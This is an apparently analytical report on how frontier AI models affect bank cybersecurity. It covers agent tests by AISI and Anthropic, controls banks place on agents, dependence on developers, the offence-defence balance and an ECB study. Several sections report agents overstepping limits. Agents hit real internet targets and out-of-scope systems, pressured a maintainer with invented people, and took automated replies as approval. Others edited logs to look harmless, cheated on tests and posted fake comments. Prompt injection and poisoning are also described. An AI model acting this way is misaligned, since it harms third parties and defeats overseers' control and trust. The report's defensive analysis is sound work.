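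AISI had a similar incident in late July, when it ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. Later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs weren't independent, and Mythos 5's rate of about one in five is only a rough guide. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

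In September, AISI reported on tests of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with the classifiers off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people install) on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally attacked other systems after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A bank therefore can't rely on a written instruction to keep an agent from attacking systems outside its assignment.

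#### How much does a bank's use resemble these tests?

Scanning source code is very different from those tests. A scanner only has to read files and report, whereas the testers told the models to attack and removed the classifiers. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and it found that the classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July.

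A bank's red team comes much closer, because it does tell the model to break in and needs access that comes with looser classifiers. If the bank is well defended, the task may also be impossible, and AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards forbidden solutions. Some of AISI's own prompts wrongly suggested that no permitted solution existed, but that can't be the whole explanation, because agents with workable instructions also turned to forbidden solutions. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed several systems as off limits but didn't specify how the agents could and could not use the internet.

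OpenAI reports more reassuring results for everyday work. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is consistent with AISI's finding that Astra attacked forbidden targets more often, since writing software and breaking into a network are different jobs. Both organisations warn that a model may behave differently when it notices it is being tested.

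AISI looked into that problem in October by replaying the July attack. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the attack rate did not fall when AISI edited the record shown to Mythos 5 to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model's output often acknowledged that going ahead would be harmful, but it went ahead anyway. In Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 started the attack 83 per cent of the time and three other models did so 0 to 13 per cent of the time, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

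Newer models seem safer, but they still misbehave. In Anthropic's simulation of the booby-trapped package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30 per cent. A bank's rate should be far lower if it defines the task properly. But even if only one test in 100 goes wrong, a bank that runs one test a week has a 41 per cent chance of at least one incident in a year.

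The usual safeguard is a technical barrier, backed by monitoring that can stop a run. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding live monitoring. Its December tests on the Zero Energy range ran without internet access, but Mathur reports that a set-up mistake still gave the models more internal access than intended. So before each run, a bank's staff should try to reach the live network from the test machine.

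The bank should also monitor what the agent does, regardless of the reasons it gives. Anthropic found that a monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

### A list worth stealing

If a thief gets hold of a report that the correction screen in the invented payments program accepts a new account number, he doesn't have to search for the flaw himself. If the report includes a demonstration, he also avoids much of the work of building the attack.

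The developer may also hold a copy of a flaw's description. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days, and its staff can read some of them. In the earlier invented example, a repair took 33 days even with AI, so Anthropic could hold a description of the flaw for nearly all the time it stayed open. An exemption from storage would remove that copy, but a bank has to arrange one separately.

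The bank itself makes more copies of each finding, in the repair queue, in an email to the supplier and probably in a backup of both. The record of the model's run is more sensitive than the finished list of flaws, because it shows step by step how the model confirmed each one. If the bank buys the scan through a security vendor, the vendor may have another copy.

An agent can also leak information. In AISI's July test, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. That agent had no bank secrets, but one with internet access and a list of a bank's unfixed flaws could publish that list in the same way.

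Removing the bank's name from the code may not disguise whose it is. In April, AISI put an agent in a sandbox and tried to keep it from knowing where it was. The agent still worked out the organisation's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of its research.

A bank can limit the damage from a leak by starting with code that would reveal little. A UK government pilot began with public code and will extend to closed code in its second phase. Before scanning its private code, the bank should find out where the provider stores the data, who can read it, when the provider deletes it and how soon the provider would report a theft. Inside the bank, the team that repairs the payments program needs only the findings about that program. Buch's letter says that banks remain fully accountable for risks from outsourced technology services, so the bank would still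 be accountable for a leak at the provider.

### Dependence on a few American developers

American banks lost access to Mythos 5 overnight in June because of a government order, and Anthropic can also withdraw access on its own. A smaller risk is that prices rise. The price of Anthropic's strongest cyber model fell by about two-thirds between April and October, but it could go back up. A technical fault at the developer could also make a model unavailable for hours.

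A bank can rely on a single AI developer more safely for scanning code than for detecting attacks. If a code scan stops for a day, the bank finds some flaws a day later. If the same model reads security alerts at night and goes down, an attacker who needs three hours could finish during the outage.

| Alternative | What it protects against | What the bank gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A second American developer | An outage, price rise or ban at one company | Simplicity, because its procedures must work with both; a US order could still cover both |
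| A European developer, such as Mistral | A US order to an American developer | Probably some capability |
| An open-weight model on the bank's own machines | Withdrawal, price rises and storage of code by a developer | Several months of progress, money for hardware, and the developer's safeguards |

Mistral, a French company, is an obvious candidate for European banks. But AISI's comparison of open and closed models covered two Chinese open-weight models and none from Mistral, so it doesn't show how much hacking or defensive skill a bank would lose by switching to Mistral. The bank would have to test Mistral's models on its own code to find out.

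An open-weight model best protects a bank against losing access, because nobody can take back a copy it has downloaded. The bank can also run the model on its own computers, so its code stays in-house. AISI found in July that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. The gap is probably smallest in reviewing new code, where GLM 5.3 did about as well as the leading closed models, and largest in long simulated attacks. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* links to a report that Hugging Face used an earlier version, GLM 5.2, to defend itself against an attack by AI agents. That suggests an open model can be useful in an emergency.

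A bank that runs a model by itself also has no outside classifier to block dangerous actions. Somebody may have tampered with the model's training data, and research by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that this may be easier than people had believed. Cutting the model off from the internet stops it from sending code out, but wouldn't help if somebody had trained it to overlook a certain kind of flaw.

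A reasonable compromise is to scan with the strongest model available and keep an open-weight one as a backup. Every few months, the bank could repeat the test on both models with 20 reinserted flaws. If the first finds 16 and the second finds 12, the bank can expect to find roughly a quarter fewer flaws when access to the stronger model is interrupted.

### Wrong findings and harmful patches

A false finding usually wastes an hour of a reviewer's time, but it does more harm if somebody acts on it. Suppose the model reports that the payments program sends some transfers without a second approval. The transfers are monthly salaries, which two people already approved when the company set them up. A programmer accepts the model's patch, which requires a new approval every time. The patch works as intended, but nobody is there to approve the transfers on payday, and thousands of people don't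 get paid.

It helps to filter the model's findings before people review them. The UK government's pilot removed low-confidence findings so that reviewers could concentrate on the rest. A bank should also check a sample of the discarded findings, because the model could assign low confidence to real flaws as well as high confidence to false ones.

The agent that writes a patch shouldn't also write the only test of it. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber skill evaluations. An agent trying to make a test pass may change the test or block only the input that the test checks. For the correction screen, someone else should write one test that tries to change the account by several routes and another that confirms clerks can still correct a misspelt name.

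A persuasive explanation can also mislead a reviewer. During an attack in AISI's simulations, Astra used fake accounts to post comments arguing against accurate security reviews. An ordinary coding assistant is unlikely to go that far, but it still makes sense for reviewers to read the changed code and test results before the model's explanation of why the patch is safe.

Reviewers need enough time to check the patches a model writes. Suppose a bank receives 400 patches from a model and four are harmful. Reviewers who catch 90% of harmful patches would miss 0.4 on average, while rushed reviewers who catch only half would miss two. The bank can limit the harm from missed patches by installing each patch on a few machines first and keeping the old version ready to restore.

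### What would a cautious bank let an agent do?

After the Hugging Face incident, several large and mid-sized US banks set up teams to study how the models had got around their restrictions. The banks have since limited their own agents' access, passwords and working time, according to unnamed sources cited by Hindustan Times. One source said banks are treating agents more like employees, with defined permissions. Those permissions could be very narrow for an agent that looks for flaws.

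The agent works on a copy of the system that has made-up customers and cannot reach the internet or the live network. AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, but a person can install the tools beforehand.

**The agent gets no production credentials.** It gets test accounts that work only on the copy and expire when the run ends. Staff need to search the copy for forgotten passwords, since an agent may use whatever it finds. Mythos 5 got into a security company's database using credentials from one of the 15 systems that had installed its package. Banks are also studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials, according to The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents*.

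Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. A bank should therefore require approval outside the conversation. If the agent wants to test another server, the network should block the connection until a named person with authority over that server signs in and allows it.

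**The bank keeps full logs** of every system the agent reached, every action it took and who approved it. The log has to be on a separate machine where the agent can't change it, because the agent in AISI's most serious case edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it. Few people should be able to read the log, since it also describes the bank's security flaws.

The bank should also set a time limit, since the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. When staff stop an agent, they also have to find and stop any programs it has started. The News International quotes Naresh Raheja, the former bank regulator, as saying that deployed agents can behave in ways that tests did not reveal, so the bank has to keep monitoring the agent after the first successful run. Stopping an agent that helps run the bank is harder than stopping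 one on a test copy, where the main effect is a late report. Banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews.

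## Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on what counts as a gain. In a hypothetical case where both sides get better models, attackers break into a bank more often, but the bank pays for extra staff and computing power, so its staff notice each break-in sooner and the bank loses less money each time.

| Per year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
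| Successful break-ins | 4 | 6 |
| Loss per break-in | €1 million | €0.4 million |
| Total losses | €4 million | €2.4 million |
| Spending on security | €10 million | €13 million |
| Losses and spending together | €14 million | €15.4 million |

Who gains depends on the measure, because the attackers break in more often but the bank loses less to attacks. Its shareholders are still worse off, because the extra spending exceeds the savings. The attackers' earnings aren't a good measure either, since an intruder who destroys a ledger may earn nothing and still cost the bank a lot of money.

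Researchers call the relative advantage of attackers and defenders the offence-defence balance. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the term to military studies, where it compares how much each side must invest to win. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead describes a shift towards defence as one that makes harm less likely and less severe. The invented bank is worse off by the first definition. The second gives a mixed result, because the bank's break-ins became more likely but less severe.

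### What favours defenders

A bank can read its own code, while a thief usually has to probe it from outside. The bank is also the one most likely to know what rules its payments program should follow. In Anthropic's test with 21 logic bugs, an agent using Mythos 5 found nearly twice as many when researchers told it the rule the program should follow. The bank doesn't have this advantage with open-source components, which anyone can read, and it loses some of the advantage with any program once a patch shows where the mistake was. A bank that buys its payments program may not be able to see the code at all.

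Some defenders also had the strongest models first. A well-staffed software maker can use that lead to fix flaws much faster. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after Mythos Preview was announced, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, who leave open whether the pace will stay high or fall as the flaws run out. A lasting fall would be good news if newer models were still searching for flaws. But a head start helps only to the extent that people fix flaws during it, and maintainers of other open-source software have fixed only a small part of what the models found.

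A supplier can fix a flaw once for all its customers. In October, cybersecurity agencies warned of serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that powers about 70 per cent of the web. The foundation behind it has two full-time employees and 13 contractors, according to UA.News' *Palo Alto Networks reports tenfold rise in incidents*, citing Politico Europe. Funding from a Linux Foundation project backed by AI companies helped find and remove the flaws for everyone. Attackers can also reuse their work, since one exploit may open thousands of websites, but the exploit stops working on any site that installs the patch.

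Each website's owner still has to install the fix. Infobae's *Los electrodomésticos inteligentes, bajo amenaza* (2026) reports that several EU governments took sites offline to keep attackers from using a PHP flaw. Someone also has to pay for repairs to shared software. Nils Adermann, a member of the PHP Foundation's board, said that only a small share of the companies that depend on PHP contribute money. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency committed €223,680 to PHP for 2025 and 2026, which might pay for one experienced programmer. Aldasoro and colleagues see a similar problem in finding and disclosing flaws, since much of the benefit goes to other firms.

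Defenders' most attractive advantage is that a supplier can check code before anyone runs it, so it doesn't have to race attackers to find the flaws. The best models in one comparison each found about three-quarters of the flaws in new code. With a review that good, a supplier that would otherwise ship 40 flaws a year would ship ten. However, AI also helps programmers write more code. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* summarises a 2025 analysis by Andrew Lohn, who expects defenders to have more products to protect, and more complex ones, although he also thinks AI may help people design safer systems. If the supplier writes four times as much code with the same density of flaws, the same review would leave 40 flaws a year.

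### What favours attackers

An attacker needs only one way into a bank's systems, so the bank has to guard them all. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that cheaper tools can therefore favour attackers even when both sides adopt AI at the same pace. A bank that uses a model to fix 990 of 1,000 vulnerabilities could still be breached through one of the remaining ten.

The bank has to succeed everywhere at the perimeter, but an attacker who gets inside usually needs several more steps to reach anything valuable, and a single alarm can stop him. In the earlier three-hour intrusion, modest chances of an alarm at each move added up to a very good chance of catching him. This is probably the best answer to the argument that one flaw is enough, though it only works for a bank that watches its network and can act on an alarm quickly.

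Attacks have also become cheap. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens. They put the July cost at $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with other frontier models, and as little as $50 to $100 with cheaper ones such as Grok or DeepSeek. At October's prices for Mythos 5.2, the same attack would cost roughly $1,600 to $3,200. Cheap models were evidently good enough for the attackers in the autumn.

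Banks can rent the same cheap models, but they spend more on the people who check the findings. If reviewers cost €100 an hour and spend an hour on each finding, checking 1,000 findings costs €100,000, whatever the model costs. An attacker can instead have his agent try each finding on the victim to see which ones work, because he doesn't have to keep the bank's server running.

Nobody has to approve an attack, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns of "flash attacks", which compromise a system before people can respond. But a thief still needs accounts to receive the money and a way to move it on before a bank freezes it, and arranging both may take weeks. Payment controls work on this slower part of the crime, so they keep much of their value even when the break-in is fast.

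Unpatched old systems also give attackers an advantage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that many organisations struggle with even basic security, so they may not adopt better defensive tools in time. This problem existed long before Mythos. Banks can do more about old systems than about the attackers' other advantages, because they can shield or switch off an old server without a frontier model, although replacing the ledger behind it takes far longer.

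### Faster repairs and longer exposure

A bank can repair flaws faster and still become less safe if attackers speed up more. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days from a flaw's disclosure to exploit it, and the bank needed 45 days to repair it. With AI, the attackers need one day and the bank needs 20, so the period in which they can exploit the flaw grows from 15 days to 19.

| | Exploit ready | Repair or shield in place | Exposure window |
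|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | day 30 | day 45 | 15 days |
| With AI | day 1 | day 20 | 19 days |
| If both sides had merely doubled their speed | day 15 | day 22.5 | 7.5 days |
| With AI and an early shield | day 1 | day 3 | 2 days |

The bank now repairs flaws 25 days sooner, more than twice as fast as before. But attackers can now exploit them 29 days sooner, so the exposure window, the time between exploit and repair, has grown from 15 to 19 days.

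The third row is encouraging because if both sides speed up by the same factor, the window shrinks by that factor, so banks could benefit from AI without using it better than attackers do. But AI doesn't speed up both jobs equally. Writing an exploit is almost entirely technical work, while 22 of the 33 days in the earlier repair example went on approvals, waiting and reaching the maintainer.

A shield could help more than any plausible gain in patching speed. If the bank starts filtering requests to the faulty correction screen on day 3 and the filter works, the bank is exposed for only two days, even if testing the patch takes until day 20.

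A bank's exposure also depends on how many groups can attack during the window. If two criminal groups could write the exploit before and 40 can now run an agent that writes it, the bank's exposure rises from 30 group-days (two groups for 15 days) to 760 (40 groups for 19 days). Even if the bank kept its window at 15 days, it would face 20 times as many potential attackers.

Planners defending an internet-facing server can sensibly assume that attackers will use a new flaw within a day, though not every flaw is exploited that quickly. The EU agency ENISA wrote in its annual report that the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in attacks is approaching zero, but also that AI lets companies find and patch flaws sooner, according to Infobae. The PHP flaws did not lead to a catastrophe. Some organisations updated or briefly shut down their systems, and some of the flaws proved harder to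 exploit than people had expected.

### Would an attacker have found the same flaw?

Repairing a flaw only prevents an attack if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it. If a bank fixes 100 flaws in its own software, the work is 12 times as useful when attackers would have found 60 of them in the following year as when they would have found five. Publishing a patch for a flaw that nobody else would have found can even do harm, because attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw before all customers have installed it.

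In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND estimated how often different people find the same flaw. They studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection and checked when other people publicly disclosed the underlying flaws. After a year, others had disclosed about 5.7 per cent. The flaws stayed out of public view for almost seven years on average. The estimate leaves out anyone who found the same flaw and kept quiet, so the true rate was probably higher.

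If that figure still held, most defensive scanning would bring little benefit, because about 94 of every 100 repaired flaws would have stayed hidden for at least another year. But people found the RAND flaws, and people search in more varied ways than models do. When eight models reviewed the same new code, all eight missed the same 23 flaws, which suggests that they also tend to find the same ones. Anthropic and Google's Project Zero are shortening their disclosure deadlines because they expect other models to find whatever flaws theirs can.

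When attackers and banks use similar models, defensive scanning becomes more valuable, because a bank can remove the flaws that attackers are likely to find. A long repair queue also becomes more dangerous. If 50 known flaws are awaiting repair, others would disclose about three of them within a year at the RAND rate. At a rediscovery rate of 60 per cent, they would find 30. The 60 per cent figure is only an illustration, because the evidence for a higher rate is indirect.

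The advantage also depends on who gets newer models first. An attacker with a newer model than the bank's can find flaws that the bank's scan missed, so a clean scan doesn't mean the bank's systems have no flaws.

### What happens when both sides search harder?

In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe examined how the balance in cybersecurity shifts when attackers and defenders both invest more. They found that extra investment may help attackers when both sides are investing little and defenders when both are investing a lot, a pattern they called offensive-then-defensive scaling.

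A similar, smaller example shows why. An attacker and a defender separately search a program that has 100 flaws. Each has the same chance, *p*, of finding any given flaw, and the defender immediately repairs every flaw he finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that he finds and the defender misses, which average 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use, on average | Chance that he has at least one |
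|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

When both sides are bad at finding flaws, the attacker finds few. As both improve, the attacker gains because he finds many flaws that the defender has missed. Once both can find nearly every flaw, the defender has repaired nearly all of them, and the attacker has almost nothing left to exploit. The last column shows that this happens very late if the attacker needs only one flaw, because even a defender who finds 99 per cent of the flaws is more likely than not to leave him one.

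A good outcome for defenders also depends on repairs. Suppose the defender repairs only 12 per cent of the flaws he finds, which was the share of the open-source flaws reported by Anthropic that maintainers were known to have patched by November. If both sides find 99 per cent of flaws, the attacker would then have about 87 usable flaws instead of one. The share repaired should rise, but when both sides can find every flaw, the attacker can use any that nobody has repaired, so better models alone can't bring about the defenders' phase.

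The example leaves out the new flaws that every software release introduces, and it treats attackers' and defenders' searches as independent. If both sides use similar models, the flaws they find will overlap more, which helps a defender who fixes them quickly.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attack and defence over time. New flaws keep appearing, and each exploitable flaw attracts attackers, whose number can grow until somebody patches the flaw. If attackers arrive too quickly for the defence, the expected number of exploits grows without limit. The defender divides a fixed budget between finding flaws and patching them. In the simulations, the right division kept the expected number of exploits lowest and let the defence withstand attackers arriving faster.

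The balance between finding flaws and fixing them affects how long the whole job takes. Suppose one person needs 100 days to find a flaw and 100 days to fix it, and that extra people shorten either job in proportion. If a bank with ten staff puts nine on finding and one on fixing, finding takes 11 days and fixing takes 100, for a total of 111. If it puts five on each, each job takes 20 days, for a total of 40. A bank that buys a better scanner without hiring anyone to make repairs is moving towards the nine-to-one split.

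*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* also compares AI that strengthens attackers with AI that helps defenders both find and patch flaws faster. To isolate these effects, it holds the rate of new flaws constant. Lohn worries that AI will raise that rate by producing more software. No such model can determine who wins unless someone measures these rates at real banks.

### The ECB's study of November 2026

*Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Gardó, Klaus and colleagues, 2026), which the ECB published on 16 November, is the fullest official attempt to weigh AI's benefits to attackers against its benefits to defenders. According to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), the paper concludes that defenders may be at a disadvantage, at least in the near term.

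AI agents reduce the skill that an attack requires, so more people can attempt one. Attackers are increasingly limited by money and less by expertise, according to Portfolio's *Az EKB szerint az AI felgyorsítja a kibertámadásokat* (2026). Defenders can use AI to find flaws, write patches and spot suspicious activity, but the best models are expensive and may slow down defenders' systems. A bank that uses an outside model may also have to share sensitive information about its security. Regulation and longer decision processes delay defenders further.

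The economists compared models using benchmark data they extracted on 11 November. Chinese models matched Mythos on simpler cybersecurity tests within four months of its April release, but only the most advanced models could handle the harder tests. American models generally led, Chinese ones tended to catch up within months, and European ones improved more slowly. Kurir's *Veštačka inteligencija ubrzava sajber napade* explains that the Chinese models also cost much less, and that users can often download them and remove their safeguards. These findings support the claim that cheap models are good enough for simple attacks at scale, but suggest that they are not good enough for attacks on well-defended targets.

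Banks' own AI tools also give attackers a new target. One method is prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds an AI system malicious instructions, for instance in a document it reads, to divert it from its task. An agent with broad access to a bank's tools could then use them on the attacker's behalf. Defenders who adopt AI quickly and carelessly may therefore lose some of its benefit.

#### How good are the data?

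The study's data are a weak basis for judging whether AI has helped criminals steal from banks. Its attack records, retrieved on 10 November, come from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, which covers publicly reported attacks that have a political dimension or involve critical infrastructure. The repository leaves out many ransomware attacks carried out for money. It broadened its rules for including cases in February 2023, which may explain part of the later rise in recorded attacks, and reports of recent attacks arrive late.

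Under DORA, banks report major technology incidents to their supervisors. CNA reports that malicious acts caused a relatively small share of these incidents between the start of 2025 and September 2026, while about a fifth began at outside providers. The euro area's banking system had suffered no systemic cyber event by the time of the analysis, and the ECB considers the banks' defences good. Its supervisors also found deficiencies at 92 per cent of banks, but a bank can have faults to fix and still be better protected than most companies.

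These figures don't show a wave of successful attacks on euro-area banks after April, which is a reason to be less alarmed. But they end in September, before the €100 million theft from Crédit Mutuel Arkéa and the attack on BRED. If attackers needed a few months to adopt the new tools, the figures end just before the effect would appear.

The study illustrates how trouble spreads with an outage that involved no attacker. In October 2025, an automated system at Amazon's cloud business failed in northern Virginia, and users in more than 60 countries reported problems, according to Portfolio. Financial services accounted for only a small share of those reports. The example supports the ECB's worry about shared providers, but it doesn't show whether AI favours attackers.

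Other counts cover more criminals but have different weaknesses. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of attacks with reported or credibly suspected use of AI, contains 80 cases from 2025 and 177 from 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out attack work partly or wholly on its own in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. Only about half of the list's 289 cases since 2023 are graded as confirmed, and some of the growth probably comes from journalists and investigators looking harder for AI. The security vendor Palo Alto Networks said it was detecting about ten times as many incidents as four months earlier, UA.News reports. Better detection would also raise that number, and the company sells protection against the threat.

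None of these sources counts the attacks that failed because a defender had already used a model to fix the flaw. The record includes attackers' successes but omits most of the defenders', so the counts can show that AI-assisted attacks are becoming more common, but not who has gained more. The ECB's conclusion therefore depends on its argument about costs and delays. That argument is persuasive because the delays the ECB names are all familiar, but the size of the disadvantage is unknown.

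### The near term and the long run

The ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, repeated the warning in a speech on the day the study came out. He said the balance could shift to attackers, at least in the short run, because financial institutions may face higher costs and tighter constraints when they use AI for defence (Bentzien, *Vujcic*). Neither he nor the study claimed that the shift would last.

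Anthropic is more hopeful about what comes afterwards. At its launch, it called Project Glasswing a step towards giving defenders a "durable advantage", partly because the same models can help to produce new software with far fewer flaws. It also acknowledged that the defensive work might take years, while the models would probably advance substantially within months. Anthropic sells the tools that this hope depends on. The two positions don't contradict each other, since they mostly concern different periods.

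Britain's NCSC is closer to the ECB's view of the next year or two. The "forced correction" it predicted in May could result in better software, but its advice is about handling the surge of patches. In June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, urged leaders to patch faster and expose fewer systems to attack, according to Aldasoro and colleagues.

Whether defenders keep their advantage depends on whether they can fix the flaws each new model reveals before the next one arrives. Suppose a better model appears every four months and reveals enough old flaws to keep a bank's repair teams busy for 15 weeks. The bank would clear its queue about two weeks before the next model filled it again. If the teams worked twice as fast, they would finish more than two months before the next model. If repairs took longer than four months, the queue would never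 empty, and attackers would always have known flaws to use, even if every model the bank bought was excellent.

The hope that defenders will gain more than attackers is most reasonable for new software from suppliers that review every change and can update their customers overnight. It is much less convincing for a 30-year-old ledger, because a model can find flaws in an evening and the bank may need years to replace the system. Any near-term advantage attackers have over banks with such systems will last as long as those systems run.

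### Large and small banks

Small banks used to be partly protected because they weren't worth the effort of attacking. If an attack costs $50,000 in skilled labour and succeeds once in 20 attempts, it is profitable only when a success brings in more than $1 million. If an agent costs $100 per attempt and succeeds once in 100, it breaks even at $10,000 per success. Laundering the money raises both thresholds, but a savings bank that skilled gangs would have ignored can now be a reasonable target.

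Large banks were always worth attacking, so cheaper attacks change less for them than for small banks. They can afford reviewers, red teams and night shifts, and several had access to Mythos within weeks of its announcement. But they also have far more systems to protect, many of them old. A large bank with a slow chain of command would have at least as much trouble as a small one responding to three-hour intrusions like those in the autumn.

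*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* concentrates on organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, and many small banks probably belong to that group. But a small bank doesn't have to adopt many itself if its provider does. CNA quotes the ECB as writing that large providers "often have privileged access" to the strongest models and the expertise to use them. If a small bank's payments program runs on such a provider's servers, it may be patched overnight without any work by the bank. If the bank runs its own copy, its few employees have to notice the patch, test it and install it.

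In return, the first bank can do little to speed up a repair that its provider considers less urgent than the bank does.
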